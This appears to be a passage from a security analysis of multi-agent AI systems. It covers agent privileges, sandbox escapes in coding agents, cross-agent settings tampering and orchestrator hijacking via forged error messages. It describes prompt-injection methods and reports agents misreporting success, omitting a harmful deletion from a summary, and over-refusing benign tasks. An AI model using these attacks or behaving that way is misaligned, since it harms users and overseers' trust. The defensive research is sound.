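Neither Nowicki nor Anthropic has worked out what each agent in this team can reach, so this analysis is new. It is based on the code and documentation, not on a test. It covers only what agents can do with their tools and through files, though they can also affect each other through the reports they send.

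In the setup as published, adding one agent's rights to another's changes very little, because all four agents have a shell in the same container. Each can already read the pricing sheet, send it anywhere on the internet and write or rewrite the proposal. Only the orchestrator can give work to other agents, but a sub-agent might gain that ability too if it planted instructions in a file and the orchestrator followed them. An attacker who uses a web page to take over the researcher therefore gains nearly as much as one who takes over the orchestrator.

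It is less clear whether the agents can alter the nine input files. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, mounted files are read-only copies, and agents write changed versions to new paths. But Pluto Security found that commands run as root, which can override ordinary file permissions. The files are therefore protected only if something root cannot control keeps them read-only. In that case, no agent can change the case studies in place, but every agent can still read all nine files and send them out.

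### The same team with tighter limits

With correct tool lists, the researcher gets the two web tools, the picker gets the three tools for reading and searching files, and the pricing modeler gets only the tool for reading files. The orchestrator needs one tool to read the product description and one to write the proposal. No agent has a shell, so none can run code in the container, and an attacker can no longer use the container's unrestricted network access.

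File limits matter once sub-agents save their work as files, as they might with a library of several hundred case studies. Each sub-agent then also needs the writing tool, and the tool's documentation doesn't mention a way to confine it to one folder. A compromised researcher could overwrite the pricing modeler's report or the finished proposal. In the setup shown in the table's last column, a program outside the model prevents this by making the input files read-only and giving each agent its own output folder.

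| Agent | As published | With correct tool lists | With file limits as well, and reports saved as files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web researcher | Read any file, send it anywhere, write the proposal | Read web pages | Read web pages and write its own report. If they obey the report, also the rights of the picker and the orchestrator |
| Case-study picker | The same | Read any file | Read any file and write its own report. If it obeys the report, also the orchestrator's rights |
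| Pricing modeler | The same | Read any file | The same as the picker |
| Orchestrator | The same, and delegate | Read any file, write any writable file, and delegate | Read any file, write the proposal, and delegate |

Most of the restriction comes from the tool lists, which give the researcher no access to files, with one exception. According to Anthropic, when a tool returns more than 100,000 characters, the platform saves the output as a file in the sandbox. A very long web page could presumably put an attacker's text into the shared filesystem this way, even though the researcher has no tool for writing files. The text would do little harm unless another agent opened the file, and a developer can cap how much a fetch returns.

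The picker and the pricing modeler can still read more than they need. A compromised picker could read the pricing sheet but pass it on only through its report. The orchestrator has no web tool, but it can ask the researcher to open a web address that contains confidential data.

Separate folders prevent the researcher from forging another agent's report. But the picker has to read the researcher's file to do its job, so an instruction in that file can still reach the picker and, through it, the orchestrator. So an attacker might gain as much as before, though with less certainty. The folders also make it possible to tell where a file came from, so a harness could label everything in the researcher's folder as web content.

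If the agents kept their shells, the folders would protect the case studies and the proposal from tampering, but they wouldn't keep the pricing sheet secret. To keep it secret, the developer would have to hide it from every agent except the pricing modeler and, if necessary, the orchestrator.

Managed Agents can provide only part of this. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach a memory store as read-only, and the sandbox then rejects writes to it at the filesystem level. The case studies could go there. The setting applies to the whole session, so it works for files that no agent needs to change, but it can't give each agent its own output folder. That would take separate sandboxes or a system that runs each agent's commands under a separate account.

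A writable memory store extends an agent's reach to later sessions. Changes appear in every session that shares the store, so agents in those sessions might also follow instructions in a changed file. Anthropic keeps earlier versions, which helps a developer undo harmful changes. It attributes each change to a session, so the developer would have to search that session's event log to find the agent responsible.

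The orchestrator can also affect things outside the container. It writes the proposal to an output folder, and the developer can download files from there. If a script automatically emailed everything in that folder to the customer, the orchestrator could in effect email the customer, even though no agent has an email tool.

### Seven escapes from coding agents' sandboxes

Coding agents provide the best evidence that attackers can use such routes, because many programs on a developer's computer trust the files in a project. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven boundary failures that the security company Pillar found in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. These products generally let the agent write inside the project folder but protect the rest of the computer.

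| Product | What the agent could use to get around the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The project's copy of Python, which an editor extension ran outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data in a folder with an unexpected name, which the editor's Git extension acted on | Fixed |
| Cursor | A file of automatic commands, which ran outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Antigravity | A file of project tasks, which the editor later ran | Google lowered the severity |
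| Codex | A Git command that Codex considered safe by name, whatever its options | Fixed, with a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The control interface of Docker, which runs containers | Fixed |
| Antigravity | macOS features missing from the sandbox's list of forbidden operations | Google lowered the severity |

Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later use. That seems slightly overstated, because only the first four rows clearly fit. In the other three, the weakness was a command, a service or an operating-system feature that the sandbox should have blocked. Their general rule, that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts, follows from the first four cases and is close to the calculation above.

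Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs, so it has a financial interest in finding many of them. The vendors' fixes are better evidence that the problems were real. None of the seven cases involved a team of agents, but the same reasoning applies whether the program that trusts the file is an editor extension or another agent's harness.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit, because the attacker has to persuade a developer to trust a malicious repository. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw, and Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk these tools introduce. Pillar's argument is stronger, because developers routinely open strangers' code and one purpose of a sandbox is to make that safe.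 The model also has to follow the planted instruction, which lowers the odds that any one attack succeeds but doesn't make the boundary stronger.

### Settings that load before the user has agreed

An attacker can sometimes supply the file without having the agent write it. Anthropic describes three vulnerability reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, about code in Claude Code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review someone's changes, and the repository contains a settings file with a hook that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran before the user could refuse.

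Anthropic's fix was to wait until the user accepts before reading or running anything from the project. This protects against a repository that is already malicious when the user opens it. But the user is accepting the folder as it is at that moment, and a team of agents keeps changing it for hours. If an agent adds a hook later, the earlier acceptance doesn't show that the user would have accepted the hook.

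### One agent changing another's settings

Developers often run two different coding agents on one project, for example to have one check the other's work. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found that some agents could weaken their own restrictions. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, notes that Microsoft's coding assistant could write project files without approval and that this might be used to gain rights. Vendors then began to stop agents from changing their own settings.

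Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, September 2025) shows that a compromised agent can compromise another by editing its settings. In the demonstration, a planted instruction takes over Copilot and makes it add a malicious tool server to Claude Code's settings. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads those settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings. Rehberger reported this to Microsoft, which didn't consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might improve its defenses. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, observed that running several agents reopens a vulnerability that sensible vendors had closed for each agent separately.

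Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found the same attack before learning of Rehberger's work and tested it on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex. Each agent usually refused to weaken its own settings but was willing to weaken the other's. Both recognized the attack and refused when one file contained the whole plan, but not when each saw only the half that concerned the other agent. Kaplan demonstrates the attack but does not report a success rate, and later models may be better at refusing.

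The sandbox did not help because it protected only the agent's own settings folder and treated the other agent's settings as ordinary project files. In the calculation, the attacker's gain is certain once the file has changed, because a harness applies these settings automatically. Changing the file is the only step that depends on a model's judgment, unless the attacker already has code running in the project, in which case no step does.

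The two agents in these experiments had different restrictions, even though the same person had chosen to use both on the same code. A shared folder is only as well protected as its least restricted agent, and here one agent could also remove the other's restrictions. The attacker therefore ended up with the weaker set of restrictions, or with none. Treating a whole team as one party overlooks this risk because it assumes there is no boundary between the agents to defend.

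### Links and mounts that lead outside

A limit on file paths can also fail because a path may be a symbolic link to a file outside the permitted directory. *GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, reports that all six coding assistants tested (Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf) would follow a link inside a project to a file elsewhere on the computer. A malicious repository could contain such a link, leading the agent to change files that control who may log in to the developer's computer.

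Several of the assistants asked the user to approve the change, but the request named the link instead of the file it pointed to. In one test, Claude Code identified the real file in its reasoning, but its approval prompt showed only the harmless name. Windsurf and Amazon Q wrote the change to disk before offering to undo it, and Augment didn't ask for approval.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf's maker acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix when Wiz published its findings in July 2026. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had agreed to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz answers that people can't give informed consent to a change when the prompt names the wrong file, which seems right. Claude Code now warns about such links. Anthropic says it added the warning on its own initiative in version 2.1.32, nine days before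 Wiz's report, but this is hard to reconcile with Wiz listing a later version, 2.1.42, as affected.

A mount can also expose more files than users are told. Anthropic had described Claude Cowork's virtual machine as having access to only two folders on the user's computer. Researchers at Accomplish AI demonstrated a flaw known as SharedRoot by connecting one folder to Cowork on a Mac and sending one short message. The agent then read and wrote files far outside that folder. According to Techzine, the virtual machine had a writable mount of the Mac's file system. The agent used a Linux flaw to become root inside the virtual machine and could then reach the rest of the Mac through that mount.

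The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* says Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. Cowork's newest version runs in the cloud by default, according to Techzine, so the escape route no longer applies to people who run it there.

If this account is accurate, the limit to one folder was enforced inside the virtual machine, where a root user could get around it. If the Mac had shared only the chosen folder with the virtual machine, becoming root would not have given the agent access to the Mac's other files. Likewise, if agents sharing a container all run as root, something outside the container has to enforce their folder limits, or their root access has to be removed.

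### Protecting configuration files

The most direct remedy is to stop agents from writing to any file that a trusted program runs or takes instructions from. With two coding agents, neither should be able to change its own settings or the other's. Claude Code and Codex each let an organization keep its central settings outside the project, where project files can't override them. Kaplan notes that neither product has these restrictions by default, and that an administrator has to set them up separately for every agent likely to handle untrusted code.

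A list of protected paths is hard to complete. Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's Linux sandbox did not properly protect a settings file if it did not exist when the sandbox started, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725*. Its folder was writable, so code in the sandbox could create the file. Cursor's rules likewise protected Git's data under its usual folder name but not under another.

It's safer to list the places where an agent may write and forbid everything else. This suits the sales-proposal team, whose agents each need one folder at most. But a coding agent must be able to change most of a project, and much of what it writes is code that somebody will run, whichever settings are protected.

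A designer can instead leave the file writable and reduce the rights of whatever runs it. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent where possible. If the test program from the earlier example ran in the documentation agent's own sandbox, with no access to the folder of builds, changing a test would give the agent no extra access. This approach is the more reliable of the two because it also covers files that nobody thought to protect.

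### Checking where a link leads

A program should follow links before it checks a path, as Anthropic advises, and tell the user where they lead. Wiz recommends that the approval prompt show the real location and warn the user if it is outside the project, and that the program write nothing to disk until the user agrees.

Resolving links before checking a file's location isn't enough in a shared folder, because another agent could replace the file with a link after the check but before the write. Attackers have exploited such gaps in ordinary software for decades. A program can prevent this by having the operating system open the file only if no link leads outside the permitted folder, which makes the check and the opening a single step. Resolving links doesn't protect against dangerous files inside the folder, which were involved in most of Pillar's findings in Cursor.

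### Separate working copies

Coding agents that work in parallel often each get their own copy of the project. Git supports this with worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to one repository. An agent can then change its copy without disturbing another agent's unfinished work, and a program combines the results later.

A worktree is mainly a convenience, though. By default, a repository's worktrees share its history, settings and hooks, so an agent that can write to these can affect the other agents. Unless the sandbox confines each agent to its own worktree, an agent with a shell can also open another agent's worktree. Giving each agent a complete copy of the repository in a separate container avoids both problems but uses more disk space and takes longer to set up.

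The code that manages worktrees can also have flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes one in Claude Code, which accepted worktrees with misleading names and could be led to worktrees outside the sandbox. Combined with symbolic links, this let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox. The victim had to download a malicious repository and run Claude Code on it. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* lists the flaw as fixed in version 2.1.163. Worktrees are still useful for keeping work organized, but this bug suggests relying on the container or the operating system for the boundary.

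### Review before merging

The main benefit of separate copies is that people can review an agent's changes before anyone else's programs use them. Cursor's Python extension ran the altered interpreter while looking for available versions of Python, so a review at the end of the job would have come too late. If the agent had worked in a copy that no outside program opened, the altered file would have done nothing until someone accepted it.

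Git shows a reviewer only the files it tracks, and developers usually configure Git to ignore a project's installed copy of Python, so the reviewer would not have seen the altered interpreter. The merge should transfer only the tracked changes and discard the rest of the agent's copy. A trusted program can then reinstall the ignored files from a clean source.

People also review less carefully as requests pile up, as happened with Claude Code's permission prompts. A program could reduce the number of requests by merging most edits after ordinary checks and holding only changes to hooks, task files or agents' settings for a person to review. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes automation that runs on the host, and recording whether each file came from the user, the repository or an agent.

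Review works less well on files that a model will read, because the harm may not be visible in any one of them. A salesperson checking the finished proposal would probably notice a paragraph copied from the internal pricing sheet. The salesperson would find it much harder to notice that a line in the researcher's file had led the picker to choose two weak case studies, because that would require reading all seven.

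## Whether an orchestrator can safely act on what sub-agents report

Even if the agents in the sales-proposal team shared no files, they would still have to exchange reports.

Anthropic describes both a benefit and a risk of having a sub-agent read a hostile web page. The sub-agent can protect the orchestrator by returning only structured facts, but if the orchestrator trusts that report more than a raw tool result because it came from inside the system, the attacker gains a new route for prompt injection. The orchestrator's safety depends on whether anything removes the attacker's text before the report reaches it, and on what it will do with any text that remains.

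### How a false error message leads to running code

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested how far an attacker can get through such reports. They distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as a file's contents, from the metadata, such as error messages and progress updates. An orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which agent to call next, and their attack forges it. The simplest version works like this:

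1. The user asks the team to show the contents of a file that an attacker wrote, such as an email attachment.
2. The orchestrator asks the file-reading agent to open it.
3. The file contains a fake security error, which states that the reader must run the file as a Python program to get access. A malicious program follows.
4. The file-reading agent reports the error.
5. The orchestrator treats the error as an ordinary obstacle and asks the code-running agent to run the file.
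6. The program opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the user's computer.

The file-reading agent only reports what it found and may be unable to run code. But the orchestrator can call an agent that runs code, and the orchestrator is meant to try another approach when the first one fails. This makes it the confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking because the attacker changes the sequence of agents that the system calls. They distinguish it from indirect prompt injection, though on a broad definition it is a form of it, since the orchestrator still acts on an outsider's text. In practice, the difference is that the attack can work even if the file-reading agent doesn't obey the text in the file.

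The researchers tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for choosing the next agent, which made five setups in all. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although CrewAI worked only with the two from OpenAI. They used three fake error messages and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times.

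In the main test, a malicious web page led the agents to download a file and run it. Averaged over the models, this attack succeeded 45–64% of the time, depending on which of the five setups was used. These averages are approximate, since a plain mean of the per-model rates would be higher, at roughly 49–77%. Indirect prompt injections from earlier research succeeded 0–1% of the time. GPT-4o never opened a reverse shell when the user asked for one directly, but teams running on it opened one in 58–90% of runs with the malicious page, depending on the setup.

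The attack was weaker in other forms. A page that contained both the false error and the program succeeded 19–22% of the time in AutoGen, and a screenshot of the text succeeded 27–36% of the time. Running the team in a container didn't make the attack harmless. In CrewAI with GPT-4o, a web page caused the agents to send out the user's personal data in 27% of runs.

One agent's refusal or warning did not always stop the team. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a reverse shell, so the file-reading agent wrote one and added a comment not to execute it, but the code-running agent executed it.

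### The same attack on newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are very old, so these success rates are a poor guide to current systems. Attacks through the orchestrator still worked on somewhat newer models. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a team with an orchestrator, an agent that reads an employee database, and an agent that sends emails. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers, which only privileged users could access. The attacker planted text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. The database agent read the text, fetched the private numbers, and returned them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to the attacker. The orchestrator passed the request to the email agent.

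This attack is harder than the false-error attack because the planted text has to steer several agents in turn. Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times, using ten attacks. Each attack had two versions, one of which required no knowledge of how the database was organized. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack. One successful attack is a low threshold for counting a model as vulnerable, but a patient attacker may need only one.

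More recently, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and also ran 949 attack cases per model against orchestrated teams with no defense outside the model. Attacks on these teams succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5.

The improvement is large, though the test probably overstates it. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and an attack can't succeed in a task the model refuses. The attacks were also fixed in advance and came from a benchmark that wasn't built around forged error messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't show it is immune to attackers who adapt.

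### Agents recruiting each other in ServiceNow

The security company AppOmni found the same weakness in Now Assist, a product from ServiceNow, which sells software for handling support tickets and other company records. Now Assist agents can find one another and hand over work. AppOmni's researcher set up a user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. As that user, he created a ticket and wrote in its description that any agent reading it should copy the contents of a second, confidential ticket into this one, and should find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.

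An administrator then used an agent that only reads and categorizes tickets. That agent recruited a second one, which could edit records, and the second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket. The edit went through with the administrator's rights because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever started the conversation. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. With more elaborate text, the researcher could also get agents to give a malicious user administrator rights.

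The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November and quoted the researcher, Aaron Costello, as calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow confirmed that the behavior was intended and clarified its documentation. By default, agents on the same channel join the same team and can discover each other, often without the administrator noticing. AppOmni sells a tool that monitors such agents, but ServiceNow's confirmation makes the basic finding hard to dispute. Developers had some warning, because Trail of Bits had released working demonstrations of control-flow hijacking that July in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025).

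### Which sub-agent the orchestrator believes

When reports conflict, the orchestrator has to decide which one to act on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies that decision with TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks. In each task, the orchestrator directs four sub-agents. Three work for the user, and the fourth has private instructions to ignore a risk, carry out an attack, or seek more control. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so any damage comes from a sub-agent it authorized. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 16 model-harness combinations and 27,826 valid runs.

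When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful advice, the orchestrator still acted on it 72.0% of the time, averaged over the 16 combinations. The rate ranged from 48% to 100%. These figures cover only runs in which contradicting evidence reached the orchestrator, so they are not failure rates for all runs. When the orchestrator could choose how many sub-agents to consult, no such evidence arrived in 73.2% of tasks in the harness with the most data. Acting on bad advice didn't always cause much damage. Kimi K2.6 acted on contradicted advice every time, yet its score for final damage was among the lowest.

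The experiments also varied the labels that described each sub-agent to the orchestrator. A label could give the sub-agent's model, its tier (top-end or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family, and it could be true, false or missing. When the family labels were reversed, the orchestrator obtained the harmful response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%. The harmful sub-agent received substantial work in 77.7% of tasks, up from 62.3%, and its advice determined what the team did in 25.3%, up from 18.1%. When the tier labels were reversed, the harmful sub-agent received permissions in 19.2% of tasks, up from 13.9%.

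The direction of these effects is more convincing than their size. The first two pairs of figures can hardly refer to the same tasks, since a sub-agent is unlikely to get substantial work in 62% of tasks and respond in only 26%. Mao and colleagues attribute the shifts to the labels alone, but in their side-by-side examples the models behind the labels also changed. A language model did the scoring, and on a sample of 96 runs it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the orchestrator had acted on contradicted advice.

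In tests with one orchestrator, MiniMax M3, trying to remedy this by proving that each label was genuine increased final damage in all three harnesses. A genuine label identifies the model that wrote a report, but that model may have just read a hostile page. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, mostly ones about how the orchestrator reached its decisions, but final damage fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two.

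### Sub-agents that check other sub-agents

Having a second sub-agent check the first seems to help a lot. In TrustFork, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 34.9% of tasks with an independent check and 63.8% without one. When all four sub-agents had reported, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if a correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came afterward. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

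However, the orchestrators chose when to check, and those that checked may have been more careful in general. When Mao and colleagues required MiniMax M3 to verify before acting, its score for final damage changed little, falling from 17.6 to 17.3 in one harness and rising by about a point in each of the others. In the first harness, the average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds.

One run shows how a check can fail. A user asked for Python advice from a local page, which also contained an instruction to delete a file named transh.txt. The first sub-agent fetched the page and deleted the file. The orchestrator then asked a second sub-agent to verify the work, and it fetched the same page, confirmed the title, headings and nine topics, and ran the same deletion command. The orchestrator's final answer summarized the Python advice and did not mention the deletion. The labels were hidden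 in this run, so misplaced trust in a particular model can't explain the failure.

Both sub-agents ran on the same model, read the same hostile text and had permission to delete files. A better checker would have had read-only access and compared the files before and after the task without opening the page.

Even a checker that resists the attack can examine the wrong thing. In another run, the user asked for a new rule in the memory file that would make the agents skip permission checks for system folders. The checker confirmed the rule's exact wording and position but did not assess its effect. The agents later refused to display the system's password file, but the rule stayed in memory.

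A checker from a different model family seems to help. The orchestrator still preferred the harmful response in 24.0% of cases after a correction from the same family, compared with 3.3% after one from another family. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) similarly recommends giving an automated checker a different prompt, persona or model, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

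The orchestrator could also give several agents the same task and combine their answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls some of the agents can defeat the usual ways of combining them. Their attack repeatedly rewrites the malicious answers, testing each version on a copy of the manager agent, and reaches success rates of up to 100%. Their defense converts each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning and selects the one most similar to a sufficiently large group of the others. The defense resisted every attack they tried, including ones designed to defeat it.

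The defense assumes that most of the agents are honest. That is reasonable if an attacker has broken into one of five agents, but less so if all five read the same poisoned page. The defense also requires paying for several agents to do each task, and the sales-proposal team has only one researcher.

### How often current models give in

A model's resistance to attack depends heavily on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases.

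Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, rising to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a single-attempt success rate of 7.03% in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The tests were different, and the attacker in the second adapted to the model, so these results do not show that the newer model is weaker.

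Claude Opus 5 does better again. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fails when the attack arrives directly in the chat, but fails more often when it arrives through tools and outside content. This pattern matters more for teams of agents.

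Companies test their own models with attacks they choose, so a public competition is a useful comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers also published 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models, so an attack that works on one model may fail against another.

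These tests mostly measure a single agent reading outside text, so they apply better to the web researcher than to an orchestrator reading the researcher's report.

### From one risky read to a whole team

A team may read thousands of outside texts, so a small risk per text can add up. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds when an agent reads hostile text once, and let *n* be the number of such reads. If the reads are independent, the chance that every attack fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

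*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 0.1%, this gives 9.5% for 100 risky reads and 63% for 1,000. With *p* at 2%, 25 reads give 40%. For a given *p*, the result depends on the number of reads, not the number of agents, so an orchestrator that reads a report containing the attacker's text adds another risky read.

Published tests with repeated attempts can be used to check the formula. The Opus 4.5 figures below are for very strong attacks and come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

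| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | About 10% | 5–6% |

In the last row, rounding in the 0.1% could account for the whole difference. In the second and third rows, the formula's estimates are clearly too high, probably because some situations are easy to attack and others almost impossible. Suppose an attack succeeds 9.4% of the time in half the situations and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%, but 100 attempts on each situation would break into only about half of them.

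The independence assumption also fails when agents share a model. In the extreme case, a given text works on that model either every time or never. If 25 agents read it, the chance that at least one obeys is *p*, the same as for a single agent. The formula is therefore best treated as an upper bound, provided that *p* is estimated from attacks as strong as those the team will face.

But shared weaknesses also make agents more likely to fail together. Suppose *p* is 2% and one agent checks another's work by reading the same page. If their failures are independent, both follow the page's instructions 0.04% of the time. If they always fail together, both follow them 2% of the time, fifty times as often. A team that uses one model throughout may therefore have fewer incidents, but its checkers are less likely to catch them. This may be what happened with the deleted file.

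The attacker also needs the orchestrator to act on the report. If the researcher must first obey the hostile text and the orchestrator must then obey the report, the chance of success is the chance that the researcher obeys multiplied by the chance that the orchestrator obeys once the researcher has. This can make the attack much less likely to succeed. Requiring both steps offers little protection against the false error message, though, because the researcher can pass that on just by honestly reporting it.

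### Fixed output formats

A system can limit what a report can contain. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model, like the one in CaMeL, return its findings in a strict, data-only format.

How much a fixed report format protects the orchestrator depends on its fields. A field that accepts only a number or an item from a fixed list can't hold an instruction, but a summary field can. The harness also has to reject reports that don't fit the format, because a compromised sub-agent may ignore a request to use it.

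A fixed list of status codes would have made the false error message much less effective. If the file-reading agent could report only "done", "not found" or "permission denied", the claim that someone had to run the file would not have reached the orchestrator as an error. The orchestrator could still encounter the claim if it then read the file's contents.

In the sales-proposal team, the researcher could be limited to choosing the hospital's priorities from a list of twenty. A hostile page could still lead it to choose the wrong ones, and the picker might then select weak case studies, but that field couldn't carry a request for the pricing sheet. The hospital's recent moves are harder to restrict because describing them takes whole sentences, which could carry such a request. Even a source link could, since a web address may contain words. The harness could paste the sentences into the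 proposal without showing them to the orchestrator, but then the orchestrator couldn't edit them or notice errors.

### Plans made before any untrusted text arrives

The orchestrator can also plan every step before any agent reads outside text, as in CaMeL. If the plan for showing a file has no step that runs code, a false error message can't add one.

An attacker can still tamper with the data that passes between steps. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company report online, summarize it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't add a recipient, but can put a phishing message in the summary, and the agent will send it. They therefore recommend giving the agent only the tools for the current step, so that it can't send email while using the calculator.

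The plan has to specify actions, not just the order in which agents take turns. One of the AutoGen setups that Triedman and colleagues tested calls its agents in a fixed rotation, so no orchestrator chooses which agent goes next. Attacks from a malicious page still succeeded 58% of the time, because the code-running agent got its turn and could run any code it found in the conversation. Many systems also replan when a step fails. If the planner reads the error message first, the attacker has another chance to influence the plan.

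Agents complete less work when they must follow rigid plans. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents, lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

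Most of the failures came from committing to a plan in advance. Some tasks needed a step that the plan didn't include. In others, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the mismatch. A plan that stops the orchestrator from obeying a hostile report can therefore also stop it from responding to a sub-agent's accidental error.

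### Limits on which agent may call which

In ServiceNow, the ticket-reading agent could do serious damage only because it could recruit an agent that edited records. AppOmni recommends splitting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. Text in a ticket could still mislead the ticket-reading agent, but its team would contain no more powerful agent for it to recruit.

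This works less well with a central orchestrator. Managed Agents already prevents sub-agents from delegating to sub-agents of their own, so the researcher can't call the pricing modeler. But the researcher can write a report that leads the orchestrator to call the modeler, and the platform will treat this as an ordinary call from an authorized agent. A useful rule has to depend on what the orchestrator has read, as in information-flow control, and not only on which agent is making the call.

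A simpler option is to keep dangerous agents out of any team that reads outside text. The false error message only works if an agent can run code, and no agent in the sales-proposal team needs to. If the developer removes the shell from all four agents, the message can't lead the orchestrator to have one of them run code. A coding team can't do the same, because it has to run code and usually has to read documentation or bug reports that strangers wrote.

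For tools that a team can't do without, AppOmni recommends requiring a person's approval whenever an agent edits records or sends email. This is more likely to work if there are few such tools, so that people don't see too many requests. Administrators also need to check that nothing overrides the requirement. ServiceNow has a setting, off by default, that removes the approval requirement from all of an agent's tools if even one is allowed to run without approval.

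## Whether keeping credentials out of the container is enough

In the ServiceNow attack, the agents already ran with the administrator's rights, and text in a ticket led them to use those rights for the attacker. Nobody stole the administrator's password. A team of agents can fail in the same way even if all its keys are kept outside its container, because an agent that can't read a key may still be able to send requests through a proxy that uses it.

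### Stealing a key and having a proxy use it

A thief with a GitHub token can use it from any computer, for anything the token permits, until it expires or its owner cancels it. An attacker who controls an agent that reaches GitHub through a proxy can do only what the proxy allows, and normally loses access when the session ends. Within those limits, though, the proxy handles the attacker's requests the same way as the user's. Logs may not show the difference either. Anthropic notes that after a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

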